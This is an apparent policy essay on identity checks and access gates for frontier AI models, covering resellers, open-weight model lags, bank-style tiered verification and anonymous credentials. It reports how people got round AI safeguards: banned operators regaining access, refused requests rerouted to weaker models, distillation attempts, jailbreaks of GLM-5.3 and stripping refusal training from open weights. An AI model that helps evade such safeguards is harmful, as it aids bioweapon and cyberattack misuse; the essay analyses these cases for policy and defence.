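Some people who buy access through resellers work on dangerous subjects. In May 2026, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions.

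Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator regained access within days. For requests that Claude would refuse, the platform also used other companies' models with weaker safeguards. So even if Anthropic had blocked the platform completely, the scientists might only have switched to a different model.

In another case, a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer spent about an hour using Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The safeguards allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but knowing which genes help a virus evade immunity could also help someone make it more dangerous.

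Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before publication, called the cases "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, but Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is about to enable a biological attack.

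The regional ban sorted these scientists by country, which is weak evidence of their intentions. It also gave them a reason to hide who they were, so Anthropic had less information to judge the risky requests. Anthropic concludes that it can offer advanced biology help safely only through programmes for trusted users. But a vaccine researcher in an unsupported country could not join such a programme and would still have the same reason to use a reseller.

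### Fraudsters and hackers

Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April, its 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio got access through resellers, as did many of the other groups in the September report.

In another case, a hacker stole a company's API key and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A sign-up check would not have helped, because the account belonged to an honest customer. Replacing the key every seven days, as Anthropic requires of organisations with Defense Access, might have limited the hacker's access to a week.

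In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The centre linked their low cost to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The proportion of attacks that use each matters because an AI company can disrupt resellers but cannot take back a model that attackers have downloaded.

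### Have the gates failed?

This evidence could mean that the gates have failed, because a Chinese developer whom Anthropic refuses to serve can get Claude at a fraction of the official price, and banned operators soon return. If every blocked attacker bought the genuine model from a reseller, displacement would be 100 percent.

Alternatively, the advertised price may leave out most of what buyers lose. Displacement is lower if a reseller secretly gives attackers a weaker model, because they can do less damage with it. Attackers may also lose time when accounts close or a model fails halfway through a task.

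Both readings seem right, but for different gates. The regional ban on ordinary models has often failed to stop people willing to break the rules. Barriers around sensitive capabilities have worked better. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu got round the regional ban, but the safeguards confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly helped with routine tasks. Zhipu tried to distil cybersecurity skills from Fable, then gave up and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff considered weaker.

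Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which only approved users can reach. This is encouraging evidence for narrow identity checks, though Anthropic can report only the attempts it detects. The results for Fable and the bird flu researcher show the value of safeguards on the models themselves, since neither case involved an identity check.

Resale also makes misuse harder to trace. A fraudster with a personal account leaves a payment record and a history of requests. If the fraudster shares a reseller's account with a dozen other people, the company may not be able to tell who sent which requests, and banning the account cuts off everyone who shares it. The name on the account may belong to someone who has never used the model. A check that pushes a fraudster from a personal account to a reseller could therefore make the fraudster harder to investigate.

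### Would stricter checks shrink the market?

Stricter checks make accounts harder for resellers to obtain, but they also send resellers more customers. Qian argues that each new barrier, from phone verification to live selfies, has created a business in getting around it. Those businesses can hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. According to Qian, brokers recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks for others, and criminals could later use those people's faces to open fraudulent bank accounts.

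How much a verification check raises resellers' costs depends heavily on how long their accounts last. Suppose a verified account costs a reseller $30 more than an unverified one and serves 12 customers. If the account lasts a month, the check adds $2.50 per customer per month. If the company detects and bans each account after three days, the reseller needs ten accounts a month, and the check adds $25. A modest check with fast detection could therefore raise resellers' costs more than a much stricter check with detection so slow that accounts last for months.

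Each honest customer a gate sends to resellers helps support a market that criminals also use. Requiring a passport from every user would send resellers many people who have an expired document or don't want to take a selfie. Checking only users who want to write exploits would send them far fewer, although those customers might pay more. This is another reason to prefer narrow gates that the earlier formula leaves out.

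The available evidence can't show whether recent checks have shrunk the market. Qian's account rests partly on informal conversations and gives no prices from before and after a new check. Hou and colleagues found rapid growth in the months after Anthropic introduced selfie checks in April 2026, but they studied free access, and interest in AI coding tools might have driven the growth.

Researchers could get better data by tracking the price of genuine access, buying from the same resellers every month and testing which model they received. If a new check worked mainly by making accounts scarce, the price should rise and the amount sold should fall. If both rose, the check probably sent resellers more customers than it took from them. If neither changed, resellers probably found a cheap way around it.

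AI companies are much better placed to measure how much access is resold, because they can see which accounts appear to belong to resellers, how long each account lasts, and how much traffic returns after a ban. A company could take the accounts it suspects of reselling, exclude any linked to serious harm, and ask the owners of a random half to verify their identities now and the rest a month later. It could then compare how much of each group's traffic stopped and how much reappeared through other accounts.

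## What is a gate worth when open-weight models are available?

A gate on a closed model can prevent only the extra harm people could do with that model compared with the best ungated one. In recent tests, the best open-weight models were about three to seven months behind the best closed ones, so much of a gate's value is temporary.

### How long did the gate on Mythos last?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could find software flaws and build complete attacks on them without human help. The company expected other models to catch up and wanted defenders to have a head start.

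- **7 April 2026.** Anthropic announced the model and gave it only to chosen defenders, as Chmura (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*.
- **16 June.** Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found its cyber skills similar to those of a closed model from February, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).
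- **August.** Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 after two weeks of safety tests with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.
- **29 September.** Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own.

The gate therefore lasted between four and five months. GLM-5.3 may not fully match Mythos Preview, and Anthropic competes with Zhipu. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

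Fasano and colleagues say the chosen defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software during those months. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. A published fix can also help attackers by showing them what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each.

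A short head start is much less useful when patching is slow. Suppose a fix takes three months to reach most computers after the flaw is found. With a five-month head start, defenders can patch in time any flaw they find in the first two months. A four-month head start leaves them only one month, so cutting the head start by a fifth halves the time they have to find flaws.

Friction for defenders uses up the same time. Security professionals whom Anthropic had not chosen could not apply for Mythos until 6 October, by which time anyone could download GLM-5.3. The gate therefore gave them no head start of their own, although they benefited if the chosen defenders fixed software they relied on, and the version of Mythos they could then apply for was newer.

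### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the overall lag on 3 December using an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Raschka gives no score for Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral.

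These lags grow every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The comparison also leaves out models that companies use internally but have not released.

Other measurements of the overall lag are somewhat longer. In May, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it.

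The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. CAISI's results show a similar pattern in software. On a public test of fixing bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Mythos Preview scored 90 percent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42 and 80 percent, respectively.

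When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap was approaching "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months. A month earlier, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) had extended a trend line from a single benchmark to predict that the gap would disappear on 3 December 2026, while warning that one benchmark might mislead. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for that same day.

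### Cybersecurity and biology

The value of a gate on a sensitive capability depends on how far open-weight models lag in that capability, which may differ from their overall lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short hacking tasks and a set of longer simulated attacks. The two models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

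The newest figure suggests the lag has stopped shrinking, at least for now. In October, Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Source and date | Area | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Best models since January | 4 months on average |
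| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

A lag in months doesn't measure how much more harm the closed model could do. Closed models improved unusually fast in April 2026, so a four-month lag in July meant a larger gap in capability than it had a year earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best closed models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. At the time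 of the test, a gate on closed models could therefore still restrict access to nearly all of this skill, even though Kimi K3 was close to the leading models in general use.

There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI tested which sensitive biology questions GLM-5.2 would answer, but not whether the answers were right. On a test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Mythos Preview 93, a difference within the margin of error. Nearly all the leading models score above 90 percent on that test, so it can't distinguish between them. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from helping somebody in a laboratory.

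SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in capability, but it gives no separate figure for dangerous biology. In April, SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-5.5 beat every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge. If open models trail by about as much in biology as they do elsewhere, they might have reached that level by the autumn. That is a guess, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

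### What still limits people who download a model?

The most capable open models need expensive hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up 320 gigabytes of memory, about ten times what a top gaming graphics card holds. CAISI ran the earlier GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. But smaller models improve too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites the group's 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. Limited hardware therefore adds some months to the wait for an attacker who has only a gaming computer.

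The price of running a model is a weak barrier for anyone who can use rented machines. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Attackers still need skill to use an open-weight model well. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, but the test gave it a way into the network and had no defenders. Someone attacking a well-run company would still have to get in and avoid detection. An experienced criminal could use the model to save time on the parts it does well, while a beginner might not notice that its code had failed.

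Many people use open models through a hosting firm, which runs the model and charges per request. The firm can ask for identification, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, just as Anthropic can with Claude. A firm that only rents out computers may know who is paying but usually doesn't see what the customer asks the model. Determined attackers can look for the host with the fewest checks or buy their own machines. Checks by hosts would therefore work mainly against people with little money or patience, who are also the most likely to give up when a gate blocks them.

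### Do safeguards in open models last?

Safeguards in open models slow down careless users more than determined ones. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but AISI says people with the weights can often easily reverse this training. AISI's testers found that refusals rarely hindered them.

Some open models refuse quite well when a request is obviously malicious. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most such requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing an attack with no stated malicious purpose. CAISI tested the model unaltered, so these results show its safeguards at their strongest.

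Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. In biology, SecureBio found that even the most cautious open model refused fewer than half of its dangerous questions, while the most cautious closed model refused almost all of them. An open model can therefore be more useful to a wrongdoer than a better closed model that refuses to help.

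### Substitutes help honest users too

In the formula for when a gate is worthwhile, a good substitute raises d, the share of blocked harm that happens anyway, and lowers V, the loss to each honest user the gate excludes. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth, so a programmer who fails Anthropic's identity check can now use one of them for those tasks. Open models are also more dependable in one respect, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy.

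If an open-weight substitute is equally useful to attackers and honest users, it reduces the harm a gate prevents and the losses from exclusion by the same proportion. Suppose everyone the gate blocks switches to the open model. If the share of the closed model's usefulness that the open one lacks is halved, the gate prevents half as much harm and each excluded user loses half as much, but the cost of running the checks stays the same.

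The next table reworks the earlier example, in which 10,000 people apply for access to one sensitive capability. The check stops 30 attackers and excludes about 500 legitimate users. Suppose each attacker would do $100,000 of damage with the closed model, and each excluded user would lose $2,000 if there were no substitute. Each check costs $30 in fees and time, ten times the earlier figure, because this capability needs some human review. All these numbers are assumptions.

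| | Large gap (80%) | Small gap (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 20% | 90% |
| Harm prevented | $2.4 million | $300,000 |
| Loss to excluded users | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the checks | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Net benefit | $1.3 million | –$100,000 |

With either gap, the harm prevented is three times the loss to excluded users. With these numbers, the gate stops being worthwhile once the gap falls below 15 percent, because the checks then cost more than the remaining gain. A company could use a test like this to decide when to relax a gate, but would need to repeat it whenever someone released a strong open model.

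The result changes if one group can use the substitute better than the other. A hospital might forbid Chinese models or have nobody who can run one, while a criminal gang has no such rule and can hire someone to run it. Suppose the gap is 10 percent for attackers but 50 percent for honest users. The gate then prevents $300,000 of harm and costs excluded users $500,000, so it does more harm than good even if the checks are free.

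The opposite is also possible, with honest users switching to open models more easily than attackers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If honest users lose only 10 percent of the value but half of the attackers' harm disappears because they can't get the open model to work, the gate prevents $1.5 million of harm and costs $400,000, including the checks. Who can use open models may therefore matter as much as how far behind those models are.

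### Can a leaky gate strengthen open models?

A laboratory that gets past the gate can train a model on the gated model's answers and publish the weights, giving everyone else some of the capabilities the gate was protecting. This may shorten the lag before open-weight models catch up. If the lag fell from six months to four, the gate would be useful for a third less time. If patching takes three months, the useful part of the defenders' head start would fall by two-thirds, from three months to one.

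Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot, Zhipu and others are fairly strong evidence that laboratories try to distill Claude on a large scale. The evidence that distillation makes their models much better is weaker. Zvi judged Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", but nobody has published a comparison with the same model trained without Claude's answers. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 trailed so far behind at exploiting software flaws. A laboratory can copy only the answers it can get, so a model distilled from Claude might be good at ordinary coding and poor at anything Claude refuses to do. The same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put less effort into cybersecurity.

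Zhipu's success with GLM-5.3 also has more than one possible explanation. Zhipu reportedly gave up trying to distil cyber skills from Fable and turned to models with weaker safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 later beat Fable 5 on a test of finding known flaws. Distilling from the less protected models may have been enough, or most of the improvement may have come from Zhipu's own training. If it came from Zhipu's own training, even perfectly enforced gates at American companies would have delayed GLM-5.3 only a little.

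### Should governments restrict open weights?

The launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July turned this question into a political dispute. US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Within days, the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and which the US military uses. It adds that closed models aren't inherently safe either, since people can breach or misuse them. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories, including NVIDIA and Amazon.

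OpenAI and Google signed a day later, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Anthropic also opposed a ban but did not sign. It asked for export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests before anyone releases a sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The best argument against restrictions is that they would mostly bind developers and defenders, not attackers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that US rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. American developers would stop publishing weights, while attackers would go on using Chinese ones. According to a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen, Zhipu makes the related argument that small security teams and volunteer open-source maintainers need good defensive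 tools, but a few companies with closed models now decide who gets them.

The best argument for restrictions is that releasing weights is irreversible, whereas a company can switch off a hosted model the same day if it proves more dangerous than expected. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because hospitals cannot change their methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replies that a defence that stops one attack can fend off millions more. That is true once the defence is installed, but hospitals are slow to install defences.

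The two-sided effect of substitutes helps separate good proposals from bad ones. A US ban on using Chinese models would take a substitute away from law-abiding American companies, but criminals abroad could keep their copies, so V would rise and d would barely fall. Tests before release make more sense because only the developer has the weights at that point. But they would lengthen the lag only if they applied to whichever company is ahead, and in December 2026 that company is Chinese. Zhipu's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes hold back voluntarily, but two weeks is far too short to patch most software.

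The US government considered a ban but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly leaves out open ones.

Events since then have unsettled some supporters of open models. In October, researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but thought the strain on emergency responders looked like the system working. A surge in disclosures is hard to interpret, because it can also come from defenders finding more flaws. A better sign of harm from open models would be the number of successful attacks in which investigators found that the attacker had used one.

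## Can checks be made lighter without admitting more abuse?

Companies can make many checks lighter without admitting much more abuse if they limit what unverified users can do. The evidence that lighter checks save money and time is fairly good, but there is much less evidence on how they affect abuse. Some methods also replace one burden with another. For example, a company that asks for fewer passports may read more of its users' prompts.

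### Smaller accounts for fewer documents

A bank that demands a full set of documents from everyone is unlikely to get into trouble with its supervisor, even if it turns away a street vendor who wants to save $20 a week. In February 2025, FATF (2025) changed its international standards to discourage this excess caution. The standards now call for "proportionate" measures, which match the risk a bank has identified and effectively reduce it. Countries must allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower, and supervisors must consider the precautions a bank already has in place. Opening an account remotely now counts as an example of higher risk only if the bank has not taken suitable precautions.

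In guidance that FATF published later that year, its president said that most people without access to financial services are not higher-risk customers and lack access because of cost or missing paperwork.

Mexico and Nigeria had tried lighter checks long before. Mexico introduced four levels of account in 2011, and Nigeria introduced three tiers in 2013. The table shows the original limits, converted at the exchange rates of the time.

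| Account | What the customer provides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, level 1 | No identification | Deposits of about $280 a month |
| Mexico, level 2 | Basic personal details | Deposits of about $1,100 a month |
| Mexico, level 3 | Full personal details, but no copies of documents | Deposits of about $3,800 a month |
| Mexico, level 4 | Full personal details and copies of documents | None |
| Nigeria, tier 1 | Photograph and basic details, which the bank need not verify | Balance of about $1,300 |
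| Nigeria, tier 2 | Details that the bank verifies | Balance of about $2,500 |
| Nigeria, tier 3 | Full identity check | None |

The limit on Mexico's level 1 accounts partly substitutes for an identity check, because a criminal who wanted to launder $1 million a month through them would need about 3,600 accounts.

More people opened accounts after these changes. According to the World Bank's Findex surveys, the share of adults with an account rose from 27 percent in 2011 to 39 percent in 2014 in Mexico, and from 30 to 44 percent in Nigeria. By 2017 it had fallen slightly in both countries. Governments also changed how they paid benefits, among other changes, so the tiers may explain only part of the increase.

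Nigeria later made its lowest tier stricter. In December 2023, its central bank told banks to link every account to a bank verification number or a national identity number, and to freeze accounts whose owners had neither. The change shows that a lighter tier can be temporary, and that people who used it because they lacked documents may later face a deadline they can't meet. It doesn't prove that criminals had abused the small accounts more than the large ones.

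According to FATF, banks in Singapore offer limited-purpose accounts to high-risk customers, such as former offenders convicted of serious financial crimes. These customers can do basic banking while the bank monitors their accounts more closely.

### What would the tiers look like for AI?

AI companies already ask for more proof before they unlock sensitive capabilities. The bank tiers suggest that spending and volume could also trigger a check. The numbers in the next table are illustrative.

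| Proof | What it unlocks | What triggers the next check |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | The ordinary model, up to 50 requests a day | Reaching the limit or asking for API access |
| Payment card | The ordinary model and API, up to $200 a month | Higher spending, or signs that one person runs many accounts |
| Identity document or equivalent credential | Heavy use; defensive security work | Asking for help with exploits or sensitive biology |
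| Evidence of relevant work | Exploit writing; sensitive biology | Asking to test critical infrastructure or to study the most dangerous pathogens |
| Review of the institution | The most dangerous work the company allows | – |

A translator with one difficult contract would probably never need to go beyond the second row. This arrangement would prevent most of the abandonment caused by passport checks, because most people would never face one.

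However, a spending limit protects an AI company less than it protects a bank. A criminal can launder at most $280 a month through an account that accepts $280 a month, but a small amount of AI use can do damage worth far more than it cost. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks cost about $85, well under a $200 limit. Spending limits are therefore better suited to bulk abuse such as distillation and resale. To prevent a single serious attack, the company has to require the check for access to the capability itself.

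People can also split their activity to stay under a limit, as money launderers do with cash deposits. Alibaba's alleged distillation campaign averaged about 850 requests a day per account at its peak, so a check triggered at 1,000 requests would have missed the average account. A check at 100 would have forced the campaign to use about 30,000 accounts or show documents for the ones it had. But it would also have applied to many honest developers, since one AI agent can send 100 requests in a day. The best threshold depends on how quickly the company can spot linked accounts.

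### India made checks much cheaper

The upper steps of a ladder still require proof of identity, so it helps if that proof is easy to provide. India's electronic KYC uses the Aadhaar identity system. The customer gives an Aadhaar number and either a fingerprint or a code sent to their phone. If these match its records, the identity authority sends the customer's name, address, date of birth and photograph to the bank or phone company, so nobody has to photocopy or post documents.

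Published estimates of the old cost range from about $10 to more than $20 per customer, while estimates of the new cost are well under a dollar. The time needed fell from days to minutes. The phone company Reliance Jio used electronic KYC to sign up 100 million customers within six months of its September 2016 launch, although its free introductory service must have helped.

The lighter check was also easier to abuse, in this case by a company that ran it on real customers. Airtel, another phone company, used the process to open accounts at its payments bank for mobile customers, many of whom didn't know they had agreed to this. Government fuel subsidies worth about 1.9 billion rupees (roughly $30 million) went into these accounts for more than three million people, who had expected the money elsewhere. The identity authority suspended Airtel's access to electronic KYC in December 2017.

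Electronic KYC can also shut people out. Manual labourers may have worn fingerprints, and a code sent by phone won't reach someone whose record lists an old number. In Jharkhand's ration shops, the households that lost food were those that had not linked an Aadhaar number. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that private companies could not rely on the law to demand Aadhaar, but a 2019 amendment let banks and phone companies use it again if the customer agreed.

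Cheaper checks can turn a gate's net cost into a net benefit. In the earlier example of a capability with a close open-weight substitute, the gate had a net cost of $100,000 because each of the 10,000 checks cost $30. At $1 each, it would have a net benefit of $190,000. This estimate is optimistic because the $30 included human review of the applicant's work, which an electronic identity check can't replace.

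### Europe's digital identity wallet is late

A reusable digital identity lets a person go through a thorough check once and then show the result to many services. The EU Digital Identity Wallet, the largest such project in Europe, is a phone app that will store digital versions of documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records. An AI company could use it to confirm a biologist's degree as well as her name.

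Every EU country is supposed to offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. In early 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency reported that no country had a deployed or certified wallet, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. By September, three countries had delivered one and the other 24 were going to miss the deadline, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026).

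In December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would be ready on time. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements. The official may have been counting only wallets that meet the final rules, which would explain why the estimate was lower than September's count.

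The wallet will be voluntary and generally free, and users can keep using other forms of electronic identity, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page by Estonia's information system authority (RIA). That choice matters for people without a smartphone. The EU will require some services to accept the wallet, but the list depends on further rules. OpenAI and Anthropic currently require physical documents for their identity checks, so a finished wallet would not help their users unless the companies changed their policies.

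### Stored documents leak

A wallet could also spare people from sending copies of a passport to one company after another. Such copies have leaked repeatedly.

The 2025 Discord breach began at 5CA, a customer service firm that used identity photos to review age appeals, and may have exposed about 70,000 users' photos. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says the intruder tried to extort money from Discord and may also have seen other people's names, email addresses and messages to support staff. Human review is one of the main remedies for a wrong rejection, but it exposes sensitive documents to more people.

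A much larger breach followed at IDScan, a US company whose customers scan visitors' identity documents at car rental offices, entertainment venues and cannabis shops. IDScan said hackers had access to its systems from 1 April to 2 September 2026 and estimated that 13 to 15 million people were affected (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). The hackers claimed to have 153 million licence records (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*). The gap may exist because some people's licences were scanned many times, or because the hackers exaggerated to attract buyers. IDScan says it has not seen the full set of stolen data because the hackers wanted payment for it.

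Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* that the stolen scans included ultraviolet and infrared images. Such images could help criminals make convincing forgeries. Adler and colleagues note that people can already buy photos of strangers holding up their passports, a pose meant to prove that the owner is present. A leak at one verification firm can therefore weaken the checks at every other company, as well as harm the people pictured.

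Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona. In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of its files on the open internet. The files showed that Persona can compare faces with watchlists and screen names for politically exposed persons, meaning people with prominent public roles and sometimes their relatives (Gioino, 2026). Persona replied that the files came from an isolated test system and exposed no personal data, and that no customer uses all 269 of its available checks (Malwarebytes, *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026). Still, applicants can't easily tell what a company has asked Persona to check beyond whether their selfie matches their passport.

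The obvious precaution is to delete documents soon after checking them. Suppose a million people a year pass a firm's check, at a steady rate. The firm would have about a million scans on file at any time if it kept each one for a year, but only about 19,000 if it deleted them after a week.

Deletion helps less when an intruder stays for months. Someone who watched the firm's systems for five months, as the IDScan hackers did at a minimum, would also see about 417,000 new scans arrive. Deleting scans weekly instead of yearly would still cut the total stolen by more than two-thirds, from about 1.4 million to 436,000, and it costs very little. Yet the journalist Brian Krebs found more than two dozen verification companies that store scanned documents, often by default, and said their customers often have to pay extra to prevent it, according to Smalley. AI companies should find out whether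 their own contracts let the verification company keep scans.

### How can someone prove one fact and hide the rest?

If a company can check users without collecting their passports, it has no passports to leak. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on credentials that prove a single fact, such as "I am over 18", without revealing the holder's name. The personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues propose are one example.

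1. The applicant shows an issuer, such as a government office, a passport or other evidence of being a real person. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential.
2. The applicant's phone creates a long secret number and sends the issuer a sealed version of it. The issuer signs the sealed version without learning the number.
3. When the person signs up for an AI service, the phone combines the secret number with the service's name to calculate a pseudonym. It will always be the same for that service, but the same person's pseudonym at another service will look unrelated.
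4. The phone sends the pseudonym together with a proof that the issuer signed the secret number behind it. The proof reveals neither the number nor the signature.
5. The service checks whether that pseudonym already has an account or a ban. If not, it opens the account.
6. The credential expires after a while, and the holder has to renew it. This limits how long a stolen or sold credential stays useful.

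The fourth step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them to you again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who couldn't see any difference would have about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be confident that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

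An issuer also needs a way to cancel credentials. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) suggests two public lists, one of valid credentials and one of cancelled ones. Software compresses each list into a short code that would change if any entry changed. The holder then proves that their credential is on the first list and not the second, without revealing which entry is theirs.

A credential could prove other facts in the same way. A security tester might show that she is accredited, and a virologist that he works at a laboratory with a biosafety committee. The AI company would still have to trust whoever issued the credential, just as it now trusts the office that issued a passport.

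### What does a company lose when users are anonymous?

An anonymous user is harder to punish. A company can ban a pseudonym from its own service, but by design it can't identify the same person's pseudonym at another company. A fraudster banned by Anthropic could go to OpenAI with the same credential and look like a new customer. The police would also have no name to investigate, although payment records or an internet address might provide one.

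Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single government or company controls who gets a credential. That also gives a banned user more chances to return. If three issuers each gave everyone one credential, the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February would have needed about 8,000 people instead of 24,000. Recruiting 8,000 people is still much harder than creating a batch of new email addresses.

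People can also rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn that "authentication farms" could appear, where people pass the check and then hand the account to another person or an AI. An anonymous credential would probably rent for less than a passport, because its owner runs less risk of being linked by name to a crime.

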